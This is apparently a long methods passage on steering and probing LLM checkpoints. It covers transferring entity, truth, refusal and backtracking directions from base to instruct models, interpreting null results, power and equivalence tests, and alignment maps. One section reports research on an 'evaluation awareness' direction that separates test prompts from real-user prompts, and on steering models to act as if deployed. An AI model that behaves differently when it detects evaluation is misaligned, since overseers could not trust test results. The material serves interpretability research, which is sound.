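The effect of steering often rises with strength and then falls. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), the expression of a steered trait peaked at low to moderate strengths, while coherence and relevance fell steadily as strength increased. The response can also be uneven, as in one example from Ferrando and colleagues. Without steering, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chat model invented a birthplace for Leo Barnhorst, a player it did not know. When steered with the "unknown" direction at strengths of 200 to 400, it declined to answer. At 500 it began to describe him as a soccer player, at 600 it declined again, and from 800 it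 mostly changed his name to Leo Barnhart.

The same α can also steer one checkpoint less strongly than another, because post-training can change the length of the activations. It is better to report the added vector's length as a percentage of the activation's length. That figure was about 200% in the entity experiment, but Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, used a vector only 0.6% as long as the activation to change how a Gemma 2 model formatted its output.

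The length of a difference-of-means vector depends on how far apart the two classes are in the source checkpoint. If the base model separates known and unknown names only slightly, its vector will be short and may fail to steer the instruct model for that reason. Rescaling the transferred vector and the instruct model's own vector to the same length tests whether the direction is the problem.

Strong steering can also make a model incoherent, which can look like a drop in hallucination because the model no longer invents facts such as birth dates. Standard tests don't always detect this damage. *Steering at the Source* (2026) steered Qwen2.5 7B towards different personas and found that knowledge and fluency scores did not predict when its answers would become incoherent. A test of instruction following missed the early breakdowns. Accuracy also needs to be measured separately from coherence.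 In *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026), the least coherent answers from steered Llama models were 30% to 35% accurate and the most coherent were 70% to 90% accurate, but the correlation between coherence and accuracy across individual answers was only about 0.3.

A good check for the entity signal is to steer towards "known" and ask about people whose birth dates the model normally gets right. If it starts getting those dates wrong, an increase in invented answers about Wilson Brown may be happening because steering impairs the model generally.

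### Entity directions from base Gemma

Ferrando and colleagues picked latents from autoencoders trained on base Gemma 2 by measuring how much more often each one was active on unknown names than on known ones, separately for players, films, songs and cities. They chose the latent whose smallest difference across the four types was largest, and chose a "known" latent in the same way. This makes the latents less likely to respond to only one type of name.

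The "known" latent lowered refusals only slightly in the 2-billion-parameter chat model, a much smaller effect than that of the "unknown" latent. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B, and in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct the "known" latent did not lower refusals at all. The invented answer about Wilson Brown is a single example. The evidence that these directions can make a model hallucinate is therefore much weaker than the evidence that they can make it decline.

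The study also has no baseline direction from the 2-billion-parameter chat model itself, because the autoencoder collection did not include that model. The results therefore don't show how close the base model's direction comes to the best one that could be taken from the chat model.

In *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (October 2026), Che and Li repeated the experiment on the same chat model with 400 questions about unknown entities. Steering raised the share of questions the model declined from 33% to 79%, with an increase of 42 to 52 points for each of the four entity types. They used a language model to judge the replies and counted any reply with a substantive answer as an answer, even if it also expressed doubt. Searching the same replies for stock refusal phrases, as the original study did, puts the share declined with steering at 92%. The effect is real and large, but the original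 figure of almost 100% is probably partly due to the scoring. The result may not extend to every model, since Vicentino, in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, found no effect from steering a single entity latent in a reasoning-tuned Qwen model.

### Truth steering and refusal steering

Du and colleagues did include native baselines. To change a model's verdict on a statement, they added or subtracted a truth direction at layers 8 to 12 of Llama 3.1 8B. For false statements, let P be the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE" before steering, and P′ the same difference afterwards. The effect is

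(P′ − P) / (1 − P)

On statements about cities, the base model's direction scored 0.90 in the instruct model, and the instruct model's own direction scored 0.88. In Mistral, the base direction scored the same as the instruct model's own direction or up to 0.02 higher on each of the six subjects.

Du and colleagues do not report a random-direction control, but the effect is too large for general damage to the model to be a likely explanation. If steering merely confused the model, P for a statement it had been certain was false would rise from −1 to 0, and the score would be 0.5. A score of 0.90 means the model came close to complete confidence in the opposite verdict. The effect is also unlikely to be just a push towards the word "TRUE" if the direction came from bare statements, as the appendix indicates.

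Refusal of harmful requests transferred much less reliably. Du and colleagues added refusal directions while the models responded to 100 harmless prompts, which a model would normally answer. The table shows the share of these prompts that the models refused.

| Target model | No steering | Base direction | Native direction | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | 1% | 85% | 100% | 0.85 |
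| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% | 8% | 100% | 0.08 |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat | 3% | 27% | 68% | 0.37 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 2% | 9% | 75% | 0.10 |

The same base direction worked well in one descendant of Llama 3.1 8B and barely at all in another. Du and colleagues suggest that DPO may have reduced the instruct model's tendency to refuse. But the two models had separate training recipes, so the difference could come from any part of either. Comparing Tülu's SFT checkpoint with its DPO checkpoint would be a better test of DPO's effect.

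Using the SFT model's direction in Meta's instruct model raised refusals to 98%. The instruct model can therefore respond to a direction from another checkpoint, and the problem lies with this particular vector from the base model. The vector may point the wrong way, or it may be too short, which the researchers can't rule out because they tried only one strength. They also took the base model's vector from the fourth-to-last token and the instruct model's from the last.

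### A direction that only the reasoning model uses

Ward and colleagues studied backtracking in a version of Llama 3.1 8B that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on a stronger model's reasoning. The model generated reasoning for 300 problems, and GPT-4o marked where it backtracked. The researchers then ran both the base and the reasoning model on these texts. For each model, they averaged the layer 10 activations about 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack and subtracted the average over the full texts. The resulting directions, one from each model, had a cosine similarity of about 0.74.

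They added each direction to each model and measured how often the model wrote "wait" or "hmm":

| Direction computed from | Added to the base model | Added to the reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | No backtracking | Much more backtracking |
| Reasoning model | No backtracking | Much more backtracking |

The two directions worked about equally well in the reasoning model. They also had a clearly larger effect than random noise, the average activation, or directions computed from other kinds of reasoning steps.

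The right-hand column shows that the base model already represents something that the reasoning model uses to trigger backtracking. Both directions failed in the base model, including the one taken from the reasoning model, which works there. This makes a poor direction an unlikely explanation for the failure, so the two models must differ in how their later layers respond. Together, the four results support the view that the models share a representation and that reasoning training put it to a new use.

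The base direction from layer 10 seems to represent something more abstract than the word "wait", such as doubt about the current step, though Ward and colleagues did not establish what. To check whether the direction directly raises the probability of "wait", they compared it with the output weights for words such as "wait" and "but", and found no substantial match. Directions from later layers did match those words but were less effective at causing backtracking.

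The evidence comes from one reasoning model, and counting two words would miss other expressions of doubt in the base model's output. The same four-way design could also test the entity signal. If "unknown" directions from both the base and the instruct model cause refusals only in the instruct model, fine-tuning has probably connected an existing signal to a new behaviour.

### Sufficiency and normal use

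A direction can change a model's answers even if the model doesn't normally rely on it. Steering may push activations to values they never reach on ordinary prompts, and later layers can respond to those values in ways that play no part in normal processing. Che and Li tested this for the "unknown" latent. Its highest value without steering was 31.7 on 400 new questions, while the published steering pushes it to about 118.

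Setting the latent to 15.5, a high but natural value, at the last token of the name raised the share of questions the model declined only from 37.0% to 38.5%, a change that could be chance. Setting it to about 118 raised the share to 49.0%, an increase of 12 points. The published steering produces roughly the same value at the name but also steers the tokens after it, and it raised refusals by 46 points. The two experiments used different samples of questions, but most of the published effect seems to depend on those later tokens, which weakens the claim that the signal acts at the name.

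Che and Li then exchanged natural values between matched questions about known and unknown entities. Let D be the difference between how often the model declines the two kinds of question. They calculated two shares:

sufficiency = (rise in refusals when known names get the "unknown" values) / D

removal = (fall in refusals when unknown names get the "known" values) / D

A direction that carried the whole difference would score 1 on the first test, and it would also score 1 on the second if the model depended on it completely. They ran both tests on the published latent and on difference-of-means directions fitted for the instruct models.

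| Direction | Sufficiency | Removal |
|---|---|---|
| "Unknown" latent, Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Difference of means, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Difference of means, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 |

Neither result for the latent was clearly different from zero. The tests can detect real effects, because a set of subject-verb agreement features in a small Pythia model scored about 0.95 on both. The latent steers the chat model strongly but accounts for little of its ordinary behaviour.

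The difference-of-means directions in Llama and Gemma behaved in opposite ways. In Llama, giving known names the "unknown" values made the model decline almost as often as it does for unknown entities, but giving unknown names the "known" values had little effect, possibly because backup components still produce the refusals. In Gemma, refusals depended on the direction, but its value alone was not enough to produce most of them. Either Llama test alone would be misleading, because the first makes the direction look like the main mechanism and the second makes it look irrelevant.

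Gemma's latent and its difference-of-means direction were found by different methods and come from different checkpoints, so the gap between them has two possible explanations. The base model's direction may have transferred badly, or a single latent may capture only a small part of the entity signal in any checkpoint. Fitting a difference of means on the base model and running the same exchanges in the chat model would separate the two explanations.

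Che and Li also tested whether the "known" latent helps the model recall facts. They asked the model about 500 entities, using a common name and a rare one for each, such as "Battlefield Play4Free" and "BFP4F". Accuracy was 11.2 points higher with the common name. Copying the entire activation from the common name to the rare one recovered 10.6 points of that difference, but copying only the latent's value recovered none.

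A failed steering attempt is just as easy to misread. Galeone and colleagues found directions in the same Gemma chat model that perfectly separated real from invented entities. Adding one of them led the model to make up more answers, even though the direction pointed towards invented entities. They also amplified an entity latent at layer 22 by up to 50 times, but refusals did not change. This is not evidence that the model does not use the entity signal, because the latent that Ferrando and colleagues used at layer 15 has a strong effect in the same model. By layer 22 of 26, the information may already have moved to other tokens.

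Galeone and colleagues also report that the cosine between their detection and refusal directions is 0.12 both before and after instruction tuning. They conclude that the gap between detecting and refusing originates in pretraining. But they computed both directions from the output weights for selected words, so the matching cosines mainly show that tuning barely changed those weights. They do not show whether the chat model's activations still vary along the same directions, or whether its middle layers respond to those directions as they did before tuning.

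Before blaming the transferred direction for a failure to steer the model, researchers need to show that the native direction works at the same layer, tokens and relative strength. They should also vary these settings for the transferred direction, because its best layer may differ from the native one's. Ward and colleagues' direction worked best around layer 10 and had little effect at low strengths, so a single weak test at layer 20 could have missed its effect.

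## How much a null result shows

A null result is a finding of no effect or no difference. Steering at the wrong layer is one of many ways to get one. Three kinds are common when researchers compare checkpoints: a frozen probe scores at chance on the target, two checkpoints' scores don't differ significantly, or an intervention leaves the answers unchanged.

### What each null has to rule out

Suppose a probe for the entity signal has an AUROC of 0.85 in a base model and 0.50 in its instruct model. The signal may have changed, but the questions or the rule for labelling answers may have changed too. The sample may also be too small for a precise estimate. With 50 hallucinated and 50 correct answers, the 95% interval around 0.50 runs from about 0.39 to 0.61. Even a precise estimate of 0.50 shows only that this probe fails, because a probe refitted on the instruct model may still succeed.

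Suppose the two scores are 0.76 and 0.75, and a test finds no significant difference. Before reporting that the signal survived unchanged, researchers have to rule out that they had too few questions to detect a loss, that both scores were near their maximum, and that opposite changes cancelled out. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) found that compressed models and their baselines had identical accuracy in 145 of 1,707 comparisons. In 128 of those 145, opposite changes had cancelled out, because the two models answered different questions correctly.

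If ablating a direction doesn't reduce refusals, the intervention may have been too weak or in the wrong place, backup components may have taken over, or the model may have refused too rarely for a drop to show. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), which concerns models' explanations of their own answers, accepts only "not established" as the conclusion from a negative intervention, because an untested component or a nonlinear code could still carry the signal. That is a sensible default, and a null result supports a stronger conclusion only if the researchers show that their test would have found an effect of a stated size.

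### Power and equivalence

Power is the probability that a test detects a real effect of a given size. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, calculated it for radiologists comparing scans. A study needs 565 cases of each class per curve to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.80. With 200 of each, the same formula gives a chance of about 42%, so a study of that size would miss the difference more often than not.

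A non-significant result cannot show that two checkpoints are equal. Lakens (2017) recommends an equivalence test, which presumes a meaningful difference unless the data reject it. Researchers first choose a margin δ, the smallest difference that would matter. They then run two one-sided tests, one to reject a difference of −δ or lower and the other to reject a difference of +δ or higher. With each test at the 5% level, both reject exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −δ and +δ.

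Suppose a probe has an AUROC of A = 0.75 on n₁ = 200 hallucinated and n₀ = 200 correct answers. The Hanley–McNeil standard error is

SE = √{[A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀)}

where Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). Here Q₁ is 0.600 and Q₂ is 0.643, so

SE = √(23.64/40,000) = 0.024

If the second checkpoint has the same AUROC on a separate set of 400 answers, the standard error of the difference is √2 times that of a single AUROC, or 0.034. The 90% interval is then ±1.645 × 0.034, or ±0.057, around the observed difference. Because this interval is wider than ±0.05, the study could not have shown that the two AUROCs are within 0.05 of each other, even if the observed difference had been zero.

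### What pairing changes

Testing both checkpoints on the same questions helps because an unusually easy set raises both scores. If r is the correlation between the two AUROCs over repeated samples of questions, the standard error of the difference is

SE_d = SE × √(2(1 − r))

Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, give an approximate formula for the power of an equivalence test. When the true difference is zero, it reduces to

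power = 2Φ(δ/SE_d − 1.645) − 1

with negative values counted as zero. For the example above and a margin of 0.05, the results are as follows.

| Design | 90% interval around a difference of zero | Chance of establishing equality if it is true | Answers of each class needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate questions | ±0.057 | 0% | about 810 |
| Same questions, r = 0.5 | ±0.040 | 32% | about 400 |
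| Same questions, r = 0.8 | ±0.025 | 89% | about 160 |

Pairing also makes real differences easier to detect. Emir, Can and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests*, calculated how many cases are needed to distinguish an AUROC of 0.80 from 0.82 with 80% power. Each class needed 2,807 cases when the correlation between the tests was 0.3, and 909 when it was 0.8.

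The correlation between two AUROCs differs from the correlation between the probes' scores. Hanley and McNeil's follow-up, *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983), has a table for converting one into the other. A bootstrap is usually simpler. The software package *pROC*, for example, resamples the examples with replacement and recalculates both AUROCs and their difference, 2,000 times by default.

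If the labels come from each checkpoint's own answers, researchers should resample whole questions and keep both checkpoints' scores and labels with each question. Pairing will probably help less, because the two AUROCs are no longer computed from the same two groups of questions.

### Ceilings and floors

A larger sample doesn't help much if the score is already near its maximum. Suppose post-training reduces the separation (d') between known and unknown names by a fifth. If d' falls from 1.25 to 1, AUROC falls from 0.81 to 0.76. If d' falls from 5 to 4, AUROC falls only from 0.9998 to 0.998, and most studies would report no change. Laubrock's probes on newspaper articles and summaries were at their maximum. Researchers can avoid this problem by using harder examples, such as less famous people, until the source probe scores well below 1.

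Interventions have the same problem. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), a study of refusal and moral judgement, found that patches had erratic positive and negative effects when the outcome was already at its ceiling.

A behaviour that is already rare can't be reduced much. After reinforcement learning, the Llama model that Song and colleagues trained declined 1% of unanswerable factual questions, so an ablation that removed every refusal would change about three answers in 300. Steering this model towards refusing would be more informative, as would comparing the logits of a refusal and an answer to measure how close it comes to refusing.

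The choice of measure can also create a floor. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered models' activations and asked them whether anything had changed. Qwen2.5 7B gave the same yes-or-no reply on every trial that could be scored, so the AUROC of its replies was exactly 0.5. But it reported lower confidence when its activations had been altered, and that confidence separated altered from unaltered runs with an AUROC of 0.647.

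### Positive controls

A positive control is a test that should succeed if the method works. In checkpoint comparisons, three are especially useful.

One control is a property that already transfers between the same two checkpoints. Du and colleagues' truth direction works in both the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B, so it should also work with the code and prompt format used for the hallucination probe. If it doesn't, the setup is probably at fault.

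For interventions, the control is the target's native baseline. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) points out that studies usually report probe-based detection and correction separately, and often on different models. Researchers therefore have to run this baseline themselves.

The third control tests the source probe on new data from the model it was trained on. If the probe fails there, its failure on the target is not evidence about the effect of changing checkpoints.

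Reblitz-Richardson shows how a null result can mislead without such a check. One test measured how much of a direction lay within a space defined by three moral directions. At the last token before Olmo 3 7B Instruct's answer, moral directions not used to define that space scored 0.40 to 0.47, while the 95th percentile for random directions was 0.557. A low score for another direction at that token therefore couldn't show that it was unrelated to morality. The activations there varied along only about 15 effective dimensions, so even random directions overlapped heavily with the space.

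A positive control should also be about as strong as the effect being tested for, because even an insensitive test can detect a very strong effect. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) ablated individual features in small Pythia models, where each feature was strongly associated with a particular next token. For 24% to 58% of the features, depending on the model and layer, ablation detectably harmed predictions of that token more than other predictions. The remaining features may have had no such effect, or the test may have missed it, so the study also used positive controls to check the test's sensitivity.

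Ferrara's null result is better supported than most. Over 11,216 paired trials, the models' replies had an AUROC of 0.5007, and an equivalence test ruled out a departure from chance of more than 0.0015. A model fine-tuned to report such changes correctly classified all 200 test runs, so the test could detect accurate reports. Probes could also detect the changes in the original models' activations, so there was something to report. However, Qwen always gave the same reply, which probably helped narrow the bound because constant replies add no uncertainty.

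A null result needs a power calculation even when the positive controls succeed. In *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (2026), a study of audio and physiological data, the positive controls succeeded for individual participants, but 30 trials per person were too few to detect any plausible effect.

### When detectors fail on a new dataset

A frozen probe can fall to chance even when the checkpoint stays the same. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) trained or tuned five detectors on Llama 2 7B's activations for RAGTruth, a set of answers based on supplied texts. They then tested the detectors on the same model's answers to SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions.

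| Detector | AUROC on RAGTruth | AUROC on SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| SAPLMA, a neural-network probe | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| ReDeEP, based on attention and feed-forward layers | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| Random forest | 0.70 | 0.50 |

Much of the success on RAGTruth came from a shortcut based on task type. The dataset combines question answering, summaries and business descriptions written from structured data. Llama hallucinated in 86% of the descriptions, compared with 52% of the answers and 46% of the summaries. A rule that labelled every description a hallucination and everything else correct had an AUROC of 0.71, and a linear probe could identify the descriptions perfectly.

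The shortcut doesn't explain everything, because logistic regression still scored 0.69 on RAGTruth's question answering alone. Its score fell to 0.51 on SQuAD. The labels may account for part of that drop, since people labelled the RAGTruth answers and a larger Llama model labelled the SQuAD ones.

Suppose researchers train a probe on a base model with one dataset, test it on the instruct model with another, and see the AUROC fall from 0.80 to 0.51. Before concluding that instruction tuning removed the signal, they need to test the probe on the base model with the new dataset and on the instruct model with the old one. If those AUROCs are 0.52 and 0.78, the new data caused almost the whole drop. Testing each checkpoint on its own answers also changes the data, even if the questions stay the same.

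Probes sometimes work on new data. In *HACK* (2025), the performance of probes for errors on facts the model knew fell by less than 5% when they were tested on prompts that induced those errors in a different way. Obeso and colleagues' probes also worked well on text from other models. In both cases the task stayed much the same. Dubanowska and colleagues recommend studying narrower targets than hallucination in general, such as whether a model knows a given entity.

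### Questions, training runs and model families

What counts as the sample depends on the claim. For a claim about two released checkpoints, the sample is the set of questions. A claim that DPO preserves the signal needs repeated DPO runs, because another run from the same starting point might give a different result. A claim about post-training in general needs several model families, and for that claim, testing three families on 1,000 questions each gives a sample size closer to three than to 3,000.

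Knopov and Shvai show how much this matters. They re-examined an experiment that had trained image models twice with each of two methods. The average AUROCs were within 0.006 of each other, but an equivalence test with a margin of 0.01 failed. Even if the methods had been exactly equal, the test would have succeeded only about 3% of the time. If τ is the standard deviation between runs, the number of runs needed per method for 80% power is roughly

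n ≥ 2τ²(1.645 + 1.282)²/δ²

With τ = 0.008 and δ = 0.01, this gives 11, and a small-sample correction raises it to 12. Because τ was estimated from only four runs, the approximate 95% interval for the required number extends from 4 to 3,542.

Testing on more questions does not remove variation between runs. In simulations where runs varied strongly, 95% intervals that resampled only the test items contained the true difference between methods about 53% of the time, regardless of the number of runs. Such an interval is valid for comparing two particular models. A null result from a single run, such as the flat probe trend in Olmo 3 RL-Zero, applies only to that run.

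The same is true of differences between models. Rathmayr and colleagues took six models and, for each in turn, excluded its answers and the test texts from a probe's training data. AUROC changed by −0.003 on average, with an interval from −0.018 to +0.013. The interval's width came from differences between the six models, so repeating the experiment with new random splits would not have narrowed it.

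### Choosing layers, prompts and margins in advance

Testing 32 layers with three prompts gives 96 results, and about five will be significant at the 5% level by chance. Dividing the threshold by 96 corrects for this but makes null results more likely. A single test has an 85% chance of detecting an effect of three standard errors, but only a 32% chance after the correction. Choosing one layer from separate source data and treating the other layers as exploratory is better. A claim of equivalence across all three prompts also requires the equivalence test to pass with each prompt. If each test has an independent 89% chance of passing, all three pass only 70% of the time.

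Researchers should also fix the margin in advance. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared ten pairs of language models and found five pairs equivalent with a margin of 0.02 in loss, and all ten with a margin of 0.03. Anyone who chose the margin after seeing the data could have reported either result. Singh audited 16 published equivalence claims and found none with a margin stated in advance.

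Some studies instead report the narrowest margin their data would satisfy, as Ferrara did. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls this an exclusion bound, because it rules out larger effects without showing that the remaining ones are too small to matter. One of its replications could exclude only effects of at least 0.43 standard deviations, and it counts that result as inconclusive. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) gives the smallest effect each of its control experiments could reliably detect. With 114 pairs of runs, that was 17 to 19 percentage points, so the experiments could easily have missed a smaller effect.

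One reasonable margin for a frozen probe is a fraction of its advantage over a text-only classifier. If the source probe scores 0.90 and the classifier scores 0.60, allowing a loss of one tenth of the difference gives a margin of 0.03.

| Null | Rival explanations | Deciding check |
|---|---|---|
| The frozen probe is at chance on the target | The questions or labels changed; the sample is small; the signal has another location or direction | Test the source probe on the new questions in its own model, then refit it on the target |
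| No difference between checkpoints | Low power; a ceiling; opposite changes that cancel out | Compare a paired 90% interval with a margin fixed in advance, on questions hard enough to show a loss, and inspect individual questions |
| The intervention has no effect | Wrong place or strength; a floor; backup components | Run a native intervention at the same place and strength, use a measure with room to move, and remove possible backups together |

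## Finding out whether a mechanism was relocated, rotated or is absent

Suppose a probe for the entity signal, fitted at layer 10 on the last token of each name, has an AUROC of 0.90 in a base model. The researchers freeze the probe and apply it to the instruct model, using 1,000 names that both models know and 1,000 that neither knows. Its AUROC is now 0.51, with a 90% interval from 0.49 to 0.53. The sample is large, the questions are the same and the labels are right for both models, so the failure to transfer is real.

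### Four explanations

A site here means a layer, a token position and a component, such as the residual stream or the output of one attention head. There are four possible explanations:

- Rotated: at the original site, the target's activations still separate known from unknown names, but along another direction.
- Relocated: they no longer do so at the original site, but activations at another layer, position or component do.
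- Absent: the target's activations don't separate the names at any site.
- Readout change: the original direction still separates the names at the original site, but later layers use it differently.

A readout change can't explain the failure above, because it would leave the probe's score near 0.90. It can explain a failure when the labels come from behaviour. For example, if a probe is meant to predict which questions a model declines, and the instruct model now declines for different reasons, the score can fall to chance even though the signal is intact. With knowledge labels, the probe still succeeds after the signal has stopped affecting the answers. Detecting that change takes an intervention as well as a probe, such as Laubrock's exchanges of activations between checkpoints.

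A claim that a mechanism is absent is only as strong as the search behind it, because nobody can test every site and every way of encoding information. For example, suppose all known names sit at 0 on some axis, while half of the unknown names sit at −2 and the other half at +2. A linear probe on that axis has an AUROC of 0.5, although distance from zero perfectly separates known from unknown names. A defensible claim of absence therefore lists what the researchers tried, such as linear probes trained with 2,000 labels on the residual stream at all 32 layers and two token positions.

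### Refitting and searching

Refitting the probe at the original site comes first because it takes the least work. If the refitted probe scores 0.89, the target still separates the names there. If its score is also near chance, the next step is to fit probes at other layers, positions and components.

When a search covers many sites, the best one can score above chance even if none carries a signal. Testing 32 layers at five positions gives 160 probes. With 200 known and 200 unknown names in the test set, the standard error of an AUROC at chance is about 0.029, so the best of 160 independent probes would score about 0.58 on average even with no signal. Neighbouring layers give similar results, which lowers that figure by an amount that is hard to predict. The simplest correction is to choose the site with half the names and score it once on the other half. Alternatively, researchers can repeat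 the whole search several hundred times, shuffling the labels each time, and require the real maximum to beat 95% of the maxima from the shuffled searches.

The source checkpoint needs the same search as the target. The entity signal in Gemma 2 levels off after about layer 9 instead of disappearing, so finding it at layer 14 of an instruct model is little evidence of relocation if the base model also has it there.

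Token position can matter as much as layer. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied a direction that separates test prompts from ordinary users' prompts. In a 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model, its AUROC at the last token was about 0.8 in the earliest layers and near chance in the rest. Averaging the probe's score over all the prompt's tokens gave an AUROC of about 0.3 in the middle and late layers. Reversing the probe's sign would turn that into 0.7, so it still separated the prompts to some extent. But the sign and threshold were chosen on two other benchmarks, and the sign was wrong for this one, so the probe may have responded to something other than whether the prompt was a test.

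### Fitting a map between checkpoints

A refitted probe can succeed even if post-training removed the source's familiarity signal, because it may rely instead on how rare the tokens in a name are. An alignment map helps to determine whether the original signal is still present. Researchers run both checkpoints on the same neutral text and learn a function that converts the target's activation at each token into the source's. They then use this function to convert the target's activations for the test names, and apply the frozen probe to the converted activations.

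Let x and y be the target's and source's activations for the same token, each with its checkpoint's mean subtracted. An orthogonal map is the matrix Q that minimizes

Σ‖Qx − y‖², subject to QᵀQ = I

It can only rotate or reflect the activations, so it preserves every length and angle. A ridge map is the matrix W that minimizes

Σ‖Wx − y‖² + λ‖W‖²

The map can also stretch, shrink and mix dimensions, and it can connect models whose activations differ in size. The penalty λ keeps the weights small so that the map doesn't fit noise.

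An orthogonal map matches the idea of rotation more closely than a ridge map does. The ridge map gives weaker evidence because it is more flexible and could rebuild the source's signal from a correlated feature, such as token rarity.

The reason to keep hallucination labels out of the fit is algebraic. If the frozen probe has weights w, its score after the map is

w·(Wx) = (Wᵀw)·x

The right-hand side is an ordinary linear probe on the target, with weights Wᵀw. In 4,096 dimensions W has almost 17 million entries, so fitting it with the labels could produce any probe weights, which would amount to refitting the "frozen" probe. The labels shouldn't influence the choice of λ or layer either. Shi and colleagues chose λ by how well the map reconstructed the source's activations on held-out responses.

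The neutral text still has to vary in the property being tested, so it should include obscure and invented names, without labels. If it mentions only famous people, it provides almost no information about how either checkpoint represents an unknown name, and a ridge map will shrink the direction for unknown names towards zero. If the frozen probe still fails with the more varied text, researchers should pass a property that is known to transfer, such as the truth direction, through the same map. If that property also fails to transfer, the problem is in the map.

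### What a rotation does to a frozen probe

A two-dimensional example shows how much a rotation can weaken a frozen probe. In the source, activations for known names average (0, 0) and those for unknown names average (2, 0), with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The probe uses only the first coordinate, so its d' is 2 and its AUROC is 0.92. If the target's activations are rotated by 60 degrees, the average for unknown names moves to (1, 1.73). A refitted probe would still have a d' of 2, but the frozen probe's d' would fall to 1, because the averages differ by only 1 in the first coordinate.

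| Rotation | Frozen probe's d' | Frozen probe's AUROC | AUROC after the correct map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 60° | 1 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| 90° | 0 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| 120° | −1 | 0.24 | 0.92 |

The correct map rotates the activations back by 60 degrees. The first coordinate of (1, 1.73) becomes 1 × 0.5 + 1.73 × 0.87, which is 2 again.

With equal noise, the frozen probe's d' is the native d' times the cosine of the angle. For the 35-degree rotation that Tsatsos measured in a distilled Llama model, this rule predicts a fall in AUROC from 0.930 to 0.89, which is close to the frozen probe's measured 0.897.

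The rule can fail badly when activations vary much more in some directions than in others, as real activations do. Suppose the two classes are 2 apart along the first axis, and the standard deviation is 1 along that axis but 5 along the second. A probe tilted 30 degrees from the first axis towards the second picks up so much extra noise that its AUROC is 0.68 instead of 0.92, even though its cosine with the best direction is still high, at 0.87.

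### Interpreting a cosine between checkpoints

In their evaluation-awareness study, Heidari and colleagues report cosines for a whole lineage. They reused 16 pairs of prompts from *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025). Each pair has two versions of the same task, one framed as a request from a real user and the other as a request from an AI evaluator. For each Olmo 3 checkpoint, they averaged the differences between the two versions' activations at the last token.

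| Checkpoints compared | Cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, DPO and Think with one another | at least 0.998 | under 4° |
| Base with any of these, 7B | 0.72 | 44° |
| Base with any of these, 32B | 0.83 | 34° |

Even the lowest of these cosines is far above chance, so the later checkpoints clearly retain part of the base model's direction. With equal noise, a frozen base probe would keep 72% of the native d' at 7B and 83% at 32B. Almost all of the rotation happened between the base model and SFT.

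The cosine between two checkpoints' directions can fall below 1 without any rotation, because both directions are estimates. Suppose each pair's difference consists of a shared part of length 1 and a part of length 2 specific to that pair. Averaging 16 pairs shrinks the specific part to 2/√16, or 0.5. Two estimates from separate sets of 16 pairs would then have a cosine of about 1/(1 + 0.25), or 0.80, even within a single checkpoint. A cosine of 0.80 between two checkpoints would match this ceiling, so it would be no evidence of a rotation.

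Researchers can measure the ceiling by splitting the pairs into halves A and B and computing a direction from each. The corrected cosine is

cos(base A, SFT B) / √[cos(base A, base B) × cos(SFT A, SFT B)]

If the cosine between checkpoints is 0.60 and the two within-checkpoint cosines are 0.64 and 0.81, the corrected value is 0.60/0.72, or 0.83. Averaging over many random splits is best.

The numerator has to compare directions computed from different halves of the prompt pairs. When both directions come from the same prompts, the pair-specific parts can carry over from one checkpoint to the next and raise the cosine. Heidari and colleagues used the same 16 pairs throughout. Their cosine of 0.998 therefore shows that training after SFT hardly changed how the models process those prompts, but it doesn't show that 16 pairs determine the direction of evaluation awareness to within 4 degrees.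 The chat template could also explain some of the gap to the base model, because the study used it for every prompt and models mostly learn that format in post-training.

In the 7B model, the peak effect of steering with this direction grew at each stage, although the direction barely moved after SFT. A readout change would produce that pattern. In the 32B model, however, steering worked best on the base checkpoint, so the growth isn't general.

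### Ridge maps between unrelated models

Shi and colleagues tested ridge maps in a much harder setting, between six vision-language models (models that answer questions about images) with different architectures. They trained a probe on one model to mark hallucinated words, froze it, and mapped the other five models' activations into the first model's space. They did this with each model as the source, for 30 transfers in total. When all six models read the same answers from a dataset, the mean F1 was 84.92%, and the averages for each source ranged from 83.68% to 85.88%.

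On answers the models wrote themselves, the averages were only 49.12% to 53.85%. Most of that difference has causes other than the maps, because native probes also scored much lower there. With LLaVA as the source, four targets had results for both mapped and native probes. On those targets, the mapped probe had a mean F1 of 49.5%, and native probes of the same design had 55.1%. Their AUROCs were almost equal, at 0.914 and 0.920. Only 6% to 10% of the words in those answers were hallucinated, which keeps F1 low even when the AUROC is high. Reusing the source's threshold probably lowered the mapped probe's F1 further.

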